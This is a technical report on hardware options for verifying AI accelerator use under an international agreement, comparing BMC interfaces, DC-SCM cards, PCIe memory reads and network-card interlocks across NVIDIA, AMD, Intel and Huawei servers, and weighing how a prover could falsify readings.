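Server makers still differ in some of the ways they implement Redfish. NVIDIA's fleet software first checks who made the server, because this determines how it handles everything else. Dell, HPE and Lenovo keep their event logs at different addresses. HPE and Lenovo also use different addresses for pending changes to the start-up settings, and Supermicro lists PCIe devices in a different place from the others. NVIDIA's engineers had to write special cases for all of these differences, and the makers of a verification module would probably have to do the same.

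### NVIDIA's controllers

The management controller on NVIDIA's GPU baseboards has its own firmware. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a guide to the DGX B300, lists one update target for everything on the GPU tray and another for the host BMC. A module that communicated directly with the baseboard's controller would therefore avoid one stage where a prover could alter the readings.

The details are not fully public. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the management specification for the eight-GPU Hopper baseboard only by its number in NVOnline, the company's partner portal. Developers can learn a lot from OpenBMC's code, but they would need NVIDIA's help to be sure they had found every command.

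A rack has many more controllers. Lenovo's guide to the GB300 NVL72 lists a host BMC for the compute tray, another BMC for the NVLink switch tray, and a separate controller for the power shelf. The rack's 27 trays therefore hold at least 27 BMCs, not counting the BlueField cards and the controllers on the GPU boards. For GPU monitoring, Lenovo refers operators to nvidia-smi, a program that runs on the server's main processor. A verifier should not rely on nvidia-smi, because the prover controls the operating system it runs on.

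### Huawei's iBMC and openUBMC

Huawei calls the BMC in its own servers iBMC. According to the page *TaiShan BMC Software*, Huawei's processor and server business, Kunpeng, offers partners BMC software with a Huawei management chip, the Hi1711. The software supports IPMI, Redfish and SNMP, an older standard for monitoring network equipment. Software outside a Huawei server can therefore use IPMI and Redfish, as it would with a Dell or NVIDIA machine.

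openUBMC is the open-source counterpart. According to openUBMC's code repository, Kunpeng supplies the operating system and the basic framework, and outside developers contribute the rest under a Chinese open-source licence. The project also works with DMTF and OCP. openUBMC (2026) added support for a newer chip, the 1712, in its March release.

The interfaces inside the server are less uniform. In a 2025 release, openUBMC published its own specification for the drivers that connect network cards and GPUs to the BMC. According to openUBMC's *GPU Adaptation Guide for Specification 1.0* (2025), the software already supports NVIDIA's proprietary protocol for plug-in GPUs, so adding another NVIDIA card should require only a new configuration file. A GPU from another company needs new code if it uses a different protocol. The guide covers identity, temperature, power and faults, but it doesn't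 mention attestation.

The standard method of discovery, the simplest task that a common module would have to perform, can fail even with similar cards from Huawei itself. The forum post *通过 BoardID 解决 Atlas 300ipro/vpro/v 系列加速卡无法识别正常区分问题* describes three Atlas 300 cards that openUBMC could not tell apart because they all reported the same four identification numbers. The developer believed that the cards' management code was closed source, and so wrote an extra component that read another number from the card.

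### Two Lenovo servers with different wiring

Lenovo's connector diagrams show how much the management wiring can vary even when the server maker and the GPU supplier stay the same.

Lenovo's *SXM5 PCIe switch board connectors* covers a board for servers with H100-generation GPUs. The board has eight connectors for high-speed cables, a power connector, a set of connectors for an interposer card, and one connector for GPU management.

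Lenovo's *Host board connectors* lists several connectors that carry management signals in a server with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL4, a board with four GPUs. Two are labeled HMC, the usual abbreviation for the management controller on NVIDIA's GPU boards. A third carries sideband signals (management signals separate from the data path) to the GB200 NVL4. A fourth supplies the board with 12-volt standby power, so at least part of the board can probably stay on while the server is off. Another cable carries sideband signals to a separate management module.

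A module built to plug into the H100 server's management connector would have no obvious connector to use in the GB200 server. The diagrams name the connectors but don't give their pin assignments, so designing an adapter would require more information from Lenovo or NVIDIA.

### China's trusted control modules

China's national standard GB/T 40650-2021 describes another device that supervises a server from outside its main processor, the trusted platform control module (TPCM). A TPCM starts before the main processor and checks the start-up firmware before the processor can run it. It relies on a trusted cryptography module, China's counterpart to the TPM security chip found in most PCs.

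OCP's security group has considered a similar arrangement. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an early draft, describes a security chip that holds the other devices in reset until they have reported their firmware. Engineers in both countries would therefore recognise the idea of a separate device that can stop a server from starting.

A TPCM checks which software a server runs but can't measure how much work the accelerators do, so it isn't a ready-made verification module. Manufacturers have also built TPCMs in several forms, including plug-in cards and functions inside other chips, so the standard doesn't provide a common socket for a module.

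Differing cryptographic standards could be another complication. Chinese trusted modules use the national algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. For accelerators, Blocker and colleagues list a signature algorithm and hash functions from US standards. Newer versions of SPDM support both families, so a module could too, but each government would have to accept evidence signed with the other's preferred algorithm.

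### The BMC's security record

The u-bmc project, an experimental open-source alternative to existing BMC software, says that such software has historically been insecure but that there is no inherent reason for this. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) presents a system that lets cloud customers check the firmware on the machines they rent. The paper lists BMCs, some GPUs and network cards, and storage devices among the threats that still needed other defences.

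Better BMC software would mainly protect the prover from outsiders. Under a treaty, the prover owns the BMC, has its administrator passwords and can decide what software it runs, so the prover can change a reading without finding a flaw in that software.

### Could shared messages replace a shared connector?

Shared messages could be largely sufficient for inventory and firmware checks. Andersen and Edery describe an arrangement in which a verifier outside the server sends a challenge, the BMC passes it to each component, and each component signs its own answer. The BMC can block or delay the answer, but it can't forge one without the component's secret key. NVIDIA's fleet software already requests signed measurements through Redfish.

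The verification module could then be a small computer on the management network. Staff could plug it into a network switch without opening a server, and one module could serve many servers. The same hardware could connect to NVIDIA, AMD, Intel or Huawei machines, because they all use Ethernet for management. Software would handle the differences between vendors, so the module's makers could correct a mistake with an update.

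However, a valid signature shows only that a genuine accelerator somewhere is running known firmware, so the prover could forward the challenge to one in another building. Inspectors could make this harder by comparing the signed identities with serial numbers on the machines, at least for a random sample. It is also unclear whether Huawei's Ascend accelerators answer SPDM challenges. If they don't, the module could record what the BMC reports about them but could not check it.

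Power and energy readings have less protection, because the requirements in version 0.5 cover signed statements about firmware but don't require an accelerator to sign its sensor readings. DMTF has a standard for encrypted messages that builds on SPDM. If accelerators used it to send their energy counters to the module, the host BMC could withhold the readings but could not change them. Some accelerators might need only new firmware to do this, so it looks like a smaller request to manufacturers than a new socket.

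The verifier would still have to trust the accelerator's own sensors and firmware, although an external module is supposed to reduce the need for such trust. An independent power meter could catch large discrepancies. Baker and colleagues warn that measuring each chip precisely may require modifying the server to place an interposer between each chip and its power supply. A less precise meter for a whole server or rack could at least be used to check whether the reported values add up to a plausible total.

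The module could instead bypass the host BMC by connecting to the I2C wires between it and the accelerator board, but this would bring back the problem of different connectors. If the module only listened, it would depend on the BMC to request the right data. If it sent its own requests, it could interfere with the BMC, which assigns all the MCTP addresses in OCP's design. Blocker and colleagues forbid two controllers from sharing the memory chip used for discovery, because such designs are less reliable.

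None of these arrangements would give the module the data or instructions the accelerators process. They could support a limit on the number of accelerators or, less reliably, on total energy use. A rule about the kind of model a company may train would need other evidence, such as samples from the data path.

The prover would also object to giving a foreign device access to the BMC. Redfish can restart servers and install firmware as well as read sensors, and NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that uses it to set power limits on individual GPUs. A module with full access could shut down a cluster. The prover could give the module a read-only account, and a firewall could block everything else. DMTF is also developing an authorisation standard for SPDM that lets a device accept or reject commands depending on which controller sent them. An accelerator could then accept the module's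 requests for measurements but reject its reset commands.

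## The Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module

In some newer servers, the BMC is on a removable card instead of the motherboard. The card, called a Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), also holds security chips and a network port. It plugs into the motherboard through a standard connector, the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Interface (DC-SCI). A verification module in this slot would be wired to much of the server's management hardware, and staff could install it without touching the accelerators. However, cards for different servers often aren't interchangeable, and outside NVIDIA's racks it is hard to tell which AI servers have the slot.

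Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains why the BMC moved from the motherboard to a separate card. Memory and PCIe signals have become so fast that motherboards need more layers and costlier insulation, while the BMC's own signals have sped up much less. Cloudflare's new motherboard needs at least 14 layers, but 8 or 10 cheaper ones are enough for the BMC and its circuits. A company can also reuse the card for several server generations, or replace it for security reasons without replacing the motherboard.

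### What the connector carries

Cloudflare designed its card with Lenovo under the name Project Argus, and the two companies published the design through OCP. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists the purpose of all 168 contacts on the card's edge. The card lies flat beside the motherboard and slides into a connector on the motherboard's edge, and two small screws hold it in place. It runs on 12 volts and uses less than 20 watts. Its three main chips are the AST2600 BMC, a programmable logic chip from Lattice Semiconductor, and a root of trust, which checks firmware before another chip runs it.

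| Signals | What they do on the Argus card |
|---|---|
| I2C and I3C, more than a dozen buses | Read power supplies, voltage regulators, memory modules and other parts |
| LTPI and serial GPIO | Carry many slow signals over a few wires |
| SPI, QSPI and eSPI | Give the CPU its start-up firmware, connect a TPM security chip, and carry messages between CPU and BMC |
| PCIe, 7 lanes | Two connect the BMC to the host; five are unused |
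| USB 2.0, 2 links | One goes to the BMC, the other to a socket on the front of the card |
| JTAG | Programs logic chips on the motherboard and debugs the CPU |
| UART, 2 ports | Provide serial consoles |
| NC-SI | Lets the BMC use the server's network card |
| PECI | Reports the health of the CPUs |
| Power and control | Supply 12 volts, detect the card, and handle the power button, resets, a lid sensor and a battery |

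The card can therefore do much more than read sensors. The CPU reads its start-up firmware from memory chips on the card, so a verification card could prevent a server from starting if it had been used to break an agreement. A prover would worry that a foreign party could use the card to block its servers in the same way, and that a malicious card could reprogram chips on the motherboard through JTAG.

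The lid sensor and battery could help a verifier by letting the card record that somebody had opened the server while it was unplugged. But a government could probably defeat a lid switch easily, so the switch wouldn't replace a sealed enclosure.

### Many signals on eight wires

Servers have many slow management signals, such as a fault alarm or a request to reset a chip. Giving each its own contact would soon fill the connector, so the DC-SCM standard sends such signals over a shared link called LTPI, short for LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface. LVDS sends a signal as the difference between the voltages on two wires, which makes it less sensitive to interference.

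A programmable logic chip on the motherboard reads the slow signals, packs them into a data stream and sends it to a similar chip on the card, which recreates the original signals. Commands from the card travel the other way. Each direction needs one pair of wires for data and another pair for a clock, for eight wires in total. The two chips first negotiate a speed that both can handle.

LTPI can carry I2C and UART as well as simple on-off signals. Lattice Semiconductor's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* combines up to five channels, and the company's *DC-SCM LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface* notes that manufacturers can add proprietary interfaces. A verifier would need to know about any such additions, since they could carry signals that a standard card can't interpret.

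The link also gives the prover another place to falsify readings. The prover owns the chip on the motherboard and could program it to report a normal temperature or a lower power draw, regardless of what the sensor measured. With a direct I2C wire, the prover would have to change the sensor or add hardware to the wire. Signed messages would be safer in both cases, as they are when they pass through a BMC.

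### Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1

| Version | Main features |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The 168-contact connector, with two serial GPIO links for slow signals |
| 2.0 | LTPI as the replacement for those links; several design decisions left to card makers |
| 2.1 | Two vertical card shapes, more functions for cards that manage two servers, another use for one JTAG contact, and corrections |

The list of changes in 2.1 comes from Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023), slides from when the working group was finishing that version. Lattice Semiconductor now offers an LTPI design for the later version 2.2, with files dated June 2026.

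Versions 1.0 and 2.0 use the same type of connector, so a version 1.0 card might fit into a version 2.0 slot. The two could still be incompatible, because the card needs serial GPIO signals and the server might offer only LTPI.

### Why the cards are not interchangeable

The manufacturer Flex sells two cards, the SCM202A for version 2.0 and the SCM202B for version 2.1 (Flex, 2025). According to Flex, the first needs a server with the 2.0 pin-out, and the second needs one with the pin-out that OCP calls 2.1 Type 1. Both cards use the same BMC chip and the same root of trust, so the main chips evidently did not prevent Flex from making a single card.

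A more likely obstacle is that the standard permits several uses for many contacts. The pin table that Nguyen and colleagues follow lets a server maker reassign the contacts for four of the PCIe lanes to USB 3, a second LTPI link, a video output or an Ethernet link. Some I2C contacts run at 3.3 volts on a card that manages one server and at 1.8 volts on a card that manages two. A card and a server can therefore both comply with the standard but use different signals on the same contact.

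Version 2.0 also leaves much of the card's construction open. Cloudflare had to choose the shape, the locking mechanism, the faceplate, the BMC and the root of trust for Argus. Other companies chose differently:

- Axiado's *Smart Secure Control Modules (SCM)* (2024) lists four cards, of which one is horizontal, two are vertical, and one fits inside servers based on MGX, NVIDIA's modular server design.
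- Open Compute Project's *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* describes a card with two USB 3.2 ports, where Argus has one slower USB 2.0 port.
- Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0*, published Axiado's own board design five months after Argus.

The Open Compute Project (OCP) has a separate family of specifications for modular motherboards, called DC-MHS, which uses the DC-SCM. OCP's *Modular Hardware System* explains that the groups responsible for the card and the motherboards are governed independently. The motherboard specifications distinguish requirements from recommendations. For example, they recommend six cable connectors of one type. A board with fewer still complies, but OCP warns that it may not work in a different application.

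OCP has tried to narrow the choices with HPM Common Circuits Type 1, a design meant to work with any brand of CPU. Open Compute Project's *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0* (2024) selects functions for the contacts in servers with one to four processors and excludes cards that manage two servers. Type 1 is probably the best existing basis for a common verification slot, and at least one manufacturer, Flex, has adopted it for its second card.

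Sharing has worked better within a single company. Cloudflare uses one BMC firmware image on several server platforms. The image reads the product's identity and then loads the right hardware description. A verification module could do the same, but somebody would have to write and test a description for every server in the agreement.

### Antmicro's reprogrammable card

The engineering company Antmicro has tried to make one card adapt to many servers. Its *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) combines an NXP processor and a Lattice FPGA on a 45 mm square module that the manufacturer solders to a DC-SCM card. The processor runs OpenBMC. The FPGA collects sensor readings, acts as the root of trust and translates between the card and the server. Antmicro has published the designs of both boards.

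Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) explains how the translation works. A small memory chip on the motherboard stores a description of the server in a standard OCP format. Before the server starts, the card reads this description and reconfigures its FPGA to match the signals that the motherboard sends over LTPI. The same card could then work in another server that has a different description.

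Antmicro demonstrated part of this on an Intel server board called Lincoln City. The card read temperatures at the CPU's air inlet and outlet and controlled the fans. The engineers wrote one configuration for the FPGA on the card and another for the logic chip on the motherboard. The demonstration used only I2C and on-off signals, with no accelerators. Under a treaty, someone would also have to reconfigure the motherboard's chip, unless the manufacturer had already set it up for such a card.

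The description file is also a weak point, because the prover controls the motherboard and could edit the file. An edited file could make the card look for a power sensor in the wrong place or fail to detect a second accelerator board. Inspectors could compare each file with a copy signed by the manufacturer and check a random sample of servers by hand.

Antmicro's open circuit boards would help with those inspections, though the NXP and Lattice chips on them are not open. Petrie and Aarne see some advantages in using an FPGA as a guarantee processor, because anyone can audit a published configuration and the chip's regular structure may make physical tampering easier to spot. An inspector could also load different but equivalent configurations, which would make it harder for a circuit hidden in the chip to target its attack.

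Remapping the signals does not help when the card is the wrong shape or the server has no slot, but an adapter sometimes can. The OpenPOWER Foundation has a design for an adapter board that lets the AC922, an older IBM server, accept a version 1.0 card so that developers can write software for the card. Each server without a slot would need its own adapter.

### Which AI servers have the slot

| Platform | What the evidence shows |
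|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | NVIDIA's own, smaller version of the card |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA's version of the card, among the tray's replaceable boards |
| Other NVIDIA MGX servers | Axiado sells a card for MGX, but individual servers may differ |
| NVIDIA HGX, AMD and Intel accelerator baseboards | Depends on the host motherboard the server maker chooses |
| Huawei Ascend servers | No public evidence of a DC-SCI slot |

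Intel helped create DC-SCM and DC-MHS, and Antmicro describes a server based on Intel's Birch Stream platform that accepts a version 2.x DC-SCM card. Birch Stream is a CPU platform, so this doesn't show that servers with Gaudi accelerators have the slot. An AMD engineer also helps lead a DC-MHS working group. But a server maker can still put AMD or Intel accelerators in a server whose BMC is soldered to the motherboard.

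Lenovo's *System I/O board (DC-SCM) replacement* instructions use "DC-SCM" as another name for the company's system I/O board. Inspectors couldn't tell from the name alone which version or pin-out a board follows, so they would have to check each model.

Huawei's machines seem less likely to have the slot, since Huawei makes its own management chips and their software. However, openUBMC works with OCP, and Huawei may have adopted the connector in a server whose drawings are not public.

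Petrie and Aarne cite a 2024 NVIDIA announcement for their statement that the GB200 NVL72's smaller card matches the standard electrically. The announcement gives the 10% reduction in size, without specifying whether that means length or area, but it doesn't mention the electrical interface and so doesn't support their statement.

They may still be right. NVIDIA derived the GB200 designs from MGX, and Axiado includes its MGX card in a range of DC-SCM 2.0 cards. But MGX covers many servers, and DC-SCM 2.0 allows the same contact to be used in several ways. Negotiators would need the pin table for NVIDIA's card, which may be in the design files NVIDIA gave to OCP.

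### The case for turning the card into a guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the standard card with one that contains a guarantee processor. They argue that the card matters less to the accelerators' performance than a network card does, so changing it should cause less disruption. Operators can replace the card without replacing the motherboard. The card already receives information about the server, such as its power use, and they think it might be possible to let it read the accelerators' memory.

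The first two advantages are real. In *Install the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)*, Lenovo tells technicians to power off the server and disconnect its cables before fitting the card. This interrupts the server's work, but it is far easier than removing eight GPUs. The power readings are less valuable because they come from the same sensors and firmware that an ordinary BMC uses.

The processor itself might fit within the card's power budget. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to re-check the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU. At the GPU's own efficiency, that would take about 5 watts, or 1/192 of a B200's 1,000 watts. Checking eight GPUs at once would take about 42 watts, more than twice what the whole Argus card uses. A card could check the GPUs in turn instead, but it would check each one less often.

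Petrie and Aarne's main objection is that the card is not on the data path. The accelerators can exchange data with each other and with other servers without any of it passing through the DC-SCI connector. The card therefore has to get its information from another component, and they warn that an attacker may find that information easier to forge. A dishonest prover could give the card false readings all year while the accelerators worked normally.

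### A card with PCIe lanes

The DC-SCI connector has its own pin assignments, and only some of its contacts carry PCIe. A DC-SCM and an ordinary PCIe card would therefore not work in each other's slots. Petrie and Aarne misleadingly describe the card as a PCIe device that is "plugged in via PCIe".

A chip on the card can be a PCIe device. On Argus, the CPU can communicate with the BMC over one lane, and the BMC can control a device on the motherboard over a second. The connector could provide up to PCIe 5.0 speed on all seven lanes, but the AST2600 supports only PCIe 2.0. A company could design a card with a faster chip and combine the four lanes that Argus leaves unconnected. That would work only if the server maker had also connected those lanes, since their contacts have other permitted uses.

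A PCIe lane to the motherboard doesn't guarantee access to an accelerator's memory. The card's requests would have to pass through the CPU or a PCIe switch, and the server's firmware and drivers would have to allow them. Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated prover might be able to fake the results of these memory reads, because the data passes through several components.

### Copying the memory of eight accelerators

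If a server with eight accelerators had the slot and allowed the card to read all their memory, the card could read 1,440 gigabytes with NVIDIA's B200, which Lenovo lists at 180 gigabytes each. It could read 1,024 gigabytes with Intel's Gaudi 3 and 2,304 gigabytes with AMD's MI350X.

A PCIe 2.0 lane makes 5 billion transfers a second, but 8 bits of data take up 10 transfers. This leaves 4 gigabits, or 0.5 gigabytes, a second. A PCIe 5.0 lane makes 32 billion transfers and wastes far fewer of them, so it can carry about 3.9 gigabytes a second. Dividing the memory by these speeds gives the shortest possible copying times:

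| Link | 8 Gaudi 3 | 8 B200 | 8 MI350X |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PCIe 2.0 lane, as on Argus | 34 minutes | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| One PCIe 5.0 lane | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Four PCIe 5.0 lanes | 65 seconds | 91 seconds | 146 seconds |

Real copies would take longer because of addresses, error checks and other traffic. The card would also have to store the data or send it elsewhere. Antmicro's card has a one-gigabit network port, which would need at least 3.2 hours to send out the contents of eight B200s. Analysing the data on the card and sending only the result would be better, and would also protect the prover's model.

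A copy made while the accelerators were working would not show their memory at any one moment. Even at the H100's memory speed of 3 terabytes a second, an accelerator could overwrite 180 gigabytes in 0.06 seconds, or 48,000 times during the 48-minute copy. Pausing the accelerators would solve this, but a daily 48-minute pause would take up 3.3% of their working time. With four PCIe 5.0 lanes, it would take up about 0.1%.

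The limited speed of the link is less of a problem because much smaller samples could still reveal a lot. If undeclared work occupied 10% of the memory, 44 randomly chosen blocks would have a 99% chance of including at least one block of it, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. If each block were one megabyte, even the slow lane on Argus could transfer all 44 in about a tenth of a second.

The verifier would still need to know what each block should contain. This is easiest when the accelerators run a finished model, because its weights stay the same. The card could compare blocks of weights with a fingerprint of the declared model, or read the same blocks twice to check that the model was not being trained. Intermediate results change constantly, so the prover would have to pause the work and explain each sampled block, perhaps by letting trusted chips recompute it.

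All of this depends on the reads returning what is actually in memory. A prover who controlled the path between the card and the memory could keep a clean copy of the declared model elsewhere and answer the card's requests from that. Random sampling wouldn't help, because every answer would come from the clean copy. Without protection for the whole path, memory reads through this slot could catch mistakes and crude cheating, but probably not cheating by a state that had prepared for them.

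### Sharing the slot with the BMC

A verification card cannot simply replace the BMC. On a server designed for Argus, removing the BMC card also removes the CPU's start-up firmware and several control signals, so the server would probably not start. If it did, the operator could no longer restart it remotely, install firmware or read its fault logs, and the fans might have nothing to control their speed. Few companies would accept this for a cluster of thousands of servers.

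The verification card would therefore have to be a BMC card too. One chip could do both jobs, but the prover would then have to run its servers on the verifier's software, or the verifier would have to trust software that the prover could change. Two separate chips would avoid this because the prover could keep its BMC and passwords, and the verifier's chip could monitor some of the same signals without being able to send commands.

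Argus already has a root-of-trust chip on several I2C buses between the BMC and the motherboard, including those intended for power supplies and voltage regulators, according to the wiring table in Nguyen et al. A verification chip in the same position could record the readings before the BMC could alter them. It would still miss readings that reached the BMC by another route, such as Redfish messages over USB from an NVIDIA baseboard.

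Putting both chips on one card would make inspection harder. The BMC chip is proprietary, and inspectors would need to confirm that it couldn't interfere with the verification chip through the shared power supply or wiring. The prover would want the same assurance that the verification chip couldn't interfere with the BMC. The card would also need separate versions for NVIDIA's smaller slot and for the different shapes and pin-outs of other servers, though all versions could use the same verification chip.

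Antmicro's card has an M.2 connector, the kind that laptops use for solid-state drives, with a PCIe link to the motherboard. A small verification device could plug in there, which would be less intrusive because it leaves the BMC unchanged. The device would have no direct access to the management buses, and other companies' cards may not have the connector.

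## PCIe slots, network cards and optical links

A 16-lane PCIe slot could give a verification module a much faster link than the few lanes on a DC-SCM, and the same card fits servers from many makers. From there the module could try to read the accelerators' memory. Farther from the accelerators, it could replace the network card or tap the optical fibres that leave the rack. In either of those positions, the module would receive data without requesting it. But in many newer machines the accelerators' network chips sit where only the manufacturer can replace them.

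### Reading memory from a PCIe slot

Network cards and storage adapters already read the memory of NVIDIA GPUs by direct memory access (DMA). NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a guide for developers, describes the process:

1. A program on the server requests a transfer from an address in GPU memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's CPU, fixes that piece of memory in place and maps it into a window of addresses that other PCIe devices can use.
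3. The card's own driver receives a list of the mapped pages and loads it into the card.
4. The card sends read requests to those addresses. PCIe switches or the CPU route them to the GPU, and the data returns the same way.

The window can be much smaller than the memory behind it. It is 256 megabytes on some older GPUs and 16 gigabytes or more on some data-centre models. To read all the memory, a card might need the driver to move the window many times, and each move can take milliseconds. Even without those delays, reading all 2,304 gigabytes in a server with eight B300 GPUs would take at least 37 seconds over 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0.

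Free slots are scarce. Petrie and Aarne note that an NVL72 tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty, but the module would have to be shaped like a drive to fit. Supermicro lists two 16-lane slots as standard in one of its eight-GPU B300 servers. NVIDIA's *Components*, part of a reference design for such servers, specifies one BlueField-3 network card per server, which would leave one slot for the module.

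One slot may not be enough to reach all eight GPUs well. According to NVIDIA, reads work best when only PCIe switches lie between the two devices. A path through a CPU is slower, and a path that crosses from one CPU to another may be extremely slow or unreliable. The B300 reference design splits the connections evenly between two CPUs, so one card would probably have a usable path to four GPUs and a poor path to the other four.

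The card would also need different software for each vendor, because the mapping depends on the accelerator's driver. The card might have no PCIe path in Huawei's Atlas 950, because its accelerators probably lack a 16-lane PCIe link.

### How the prover could answer with a decoy

As with reads through a DC-SCM, the prover could answer with a clean copy of the declared model. It could modify the driver to give the card only the pages that hold that copy. It might not even need to modify anything, because NVIDIA's driver currently maps memory by default only for the program that owns it, so the program under inspection has to cooperate.

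The prover could also redirect the requests before they reach the GPU. Most server CPUs contain an IOMMU, which translates the addresses PCIe devices use. NVIDIA requires operators to turn off this translation for direct reads, but the prover controls the setting and could leave it on. A modified PCIe switch could also respond in place of the GPU.

Honest servers can return wrong data too. If a copy inside the GPU hasn't finished, a card may read the old contents. The verifier therefore couldn't treat every mismatch as cheating.

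Baker and colleagues suggest a test that would make decoys harder to use. A device with a channel into the cluster uploads enough random data to fill the cluster's memory, then checks that the cluster can return it. Random data can't be compressed, so it should leave no room for a hidden workload.

The prover may be able to keep a hidden model on the GPUs by storing most of the random data in CPU memory. NVIDIA's reference design recommends at least 2 terabytes of CPU memory, nearly as much as the 2.3 terabytes on the eight GPUs. The reply would travel over PCIe in either case, so its speed might not reveal where the data was stored. The verifier would have to fill the CPU memory as well, and probably the drives, and the server could do no other work during the test.

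### Why confidential computing blocks the read

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect a customer's work from the owner of the server. Its designers assume that the owner may control the operating system and tamper with the PCIe bus, so a verification card on that bus is untrusted, like any other device there.

NVIDIA documents its confidential computing mode sparsely, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting communication on an H100 server and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. When the mode starts, the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the CPU agree on secret keys. A security processor, probably the one NVIDIA calls SEC2, sets up a protected region in the GPU's memory, and a firewall keeps other PCIe devices out of it. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data and instructions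 through a buffer in ordinary memory. A verification card could read the buffer but would see only ciphertext.

Sources disagree about whether newer GPUs also encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 does. *CloakLM* (2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell control access to the memory but don't encrypt it, because encrypting every access would be too slow. The difference would matter to someone probing the memory chips, but not to a card in a PCIe slot, which can't get past the access control in either case.

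The two governments could agree to leave confidential computing off during normal work, as Baker and colleagues propose, or disclose the keys only to chips that the prover oversees. The first option would make the prover's models easier to steal. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to give other devices access anyway, because network cards need direct access for confidential computing to work efficiently across many servers. A verification card could perhaps get access the same way. But it would then depend on NVIDIA's firmware to give it the right memory, which is a poor result for a device meant to make trust in the accelerator unnecessary.

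### The network card as an interlock

An interlock, a device that sits on the only path into the accelerator, doesn't have this problem with requests. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to retrofit one, at least for traffic between servers.

Their argument starts from the way large models train, on thousands of accelerators that keep exchanging results. Viewed alone, an accelerator seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever the larger job is. The traffic between accelerators shows which of them are working together, and much of it passes through network cards. Modern cards also have their own processors and encryption hardware, and are usually simpler than a CPU. In its Nitro system, Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers, and it has replaced the network cards in its NVL72 racks.

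The card could also control which accelerators join a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted links as a way to verify which accelerators are connected, or to limit their number. Petrie and Aarne give a protocol for this in which the prover first declares which devices will send data to which. Each card then looks up the public keys of its approved partners, creates a session key for the data it sends, and encrypts that key separately for each partner. An accelerator outside the declared group could receive the traffic but not read it.

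Each sender uses one key for all its partners, so a single compromised card could read that sender's traffic or forge messages from it. Some network switches add up results in transit, so they would need to decrypt the data and would also have to be part of the trusted system.

The link speeds also support using a network card. Petrie and Aarne used the H100. The B300 figures below come from NVIDIA's reference design. All link speeds are totals for both directions.

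| Connection of one GPU | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 3,000 GB/s | up to 8,000 GB/s |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| PCIe link to the host | 128 GB/s | about 128 GB/s |
| Network to other servers | not in their comparison | 200 GB/s |

An interlock on the B300's network connection would handle a fortieth of the memory's data rate, so it would be far easier to build than one beside the memory. But the network carries at most a tenth of the data the GPU can exchange over NVLink and the network together. NVLink speed doubled between these two GPUs and doubles again with Rubin, while the host link stayed the same. The prover can therefore do more and more inside one NVLink group without using the network card.

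Replacing the card would also be disruptive. Large cloud companies use their own hardware and protocols to manage and encrypt their networks. Petrie and Aarne expect that a verified replacement would be possible but costly. The replacement would have to be updated for each new generation of network, whereas a simple sensor could stay in place for years.

### Where the network chip sits

A replacement card only works in a server that has a card it can replace. Many accelerators have two kinds of outside connection, one to other accelerators and another to storage and users. The table covers connections to accelerators outside the server or supernode.

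| Platform | Location of the network chip | Could another card replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA HGX H100, H200 and B200 | Separate cards on the host side | Yes |
| NVIDIA HGX B300 | Eight ConnectX-8 chips on the GPU baseboard | No |
| NVIDIA GPUs on PCIe cards, in the newer MGX design | Four ConnectX-8 chips on the board that holds the GPU slots | Only with a different board |
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | In the compute tray | Amazon has done it; most buyers use NVIDIA's |
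| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Two chips on each Orchid board | Not under NVIDIA's rules |
| AMD MI350X | Beyond the baseboard's PCIe links | Yes, if the server maker uses cards |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Ethernet ports in the accelerator | No |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | The accelerators' own interfaces | Apparently not |

H100-generation servers are the easiest case. Their GPUs reach the network over PCIe, so a module with PCIe on one side and Ethernet on the other could do the network card's job. AMD's eight-accelerator boards allow a similar arrangement. If the server has one network card for each of its eight accelerators, the verifier needs eight modules, because traffic could bypass them through any connection left without one.

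ServeTheHome reports that the B300's onboard network chips leave server makers no choice of network between GPUs, though they have more choice in the connection to storage and users. It also describes an NVIDIA board for PCIe GPU cards with four ConnectX-8 chips underneath and two GPU slots for each chip, so servers that use ordinary PCIe cards may have fixed network chips too.

The ConnectX-8 is almost in the right place for an interlock. It combines a network card with a PCIe switch, and NVIDIA says it connects directly to the GPUs in the DGX B300. If the host links also pass through it, as seems likely, it carries all GPU traffic except NVLink. NVIDIA could perhaps write firmware that samples this traffic and signs the results, which would need no new hardware but would require a Chinese verifier to trust an NVIDIA chip to monitor NVIDIA GPUs.

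In the GB300 rack, the ConnectX-8 network chip has one link to the GPU and another to the Grace CPU, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed*. The GPU also has its own fast link to that CPU, so data could bypass the ConnectX-8 by leaving through the CPU and a different network card.

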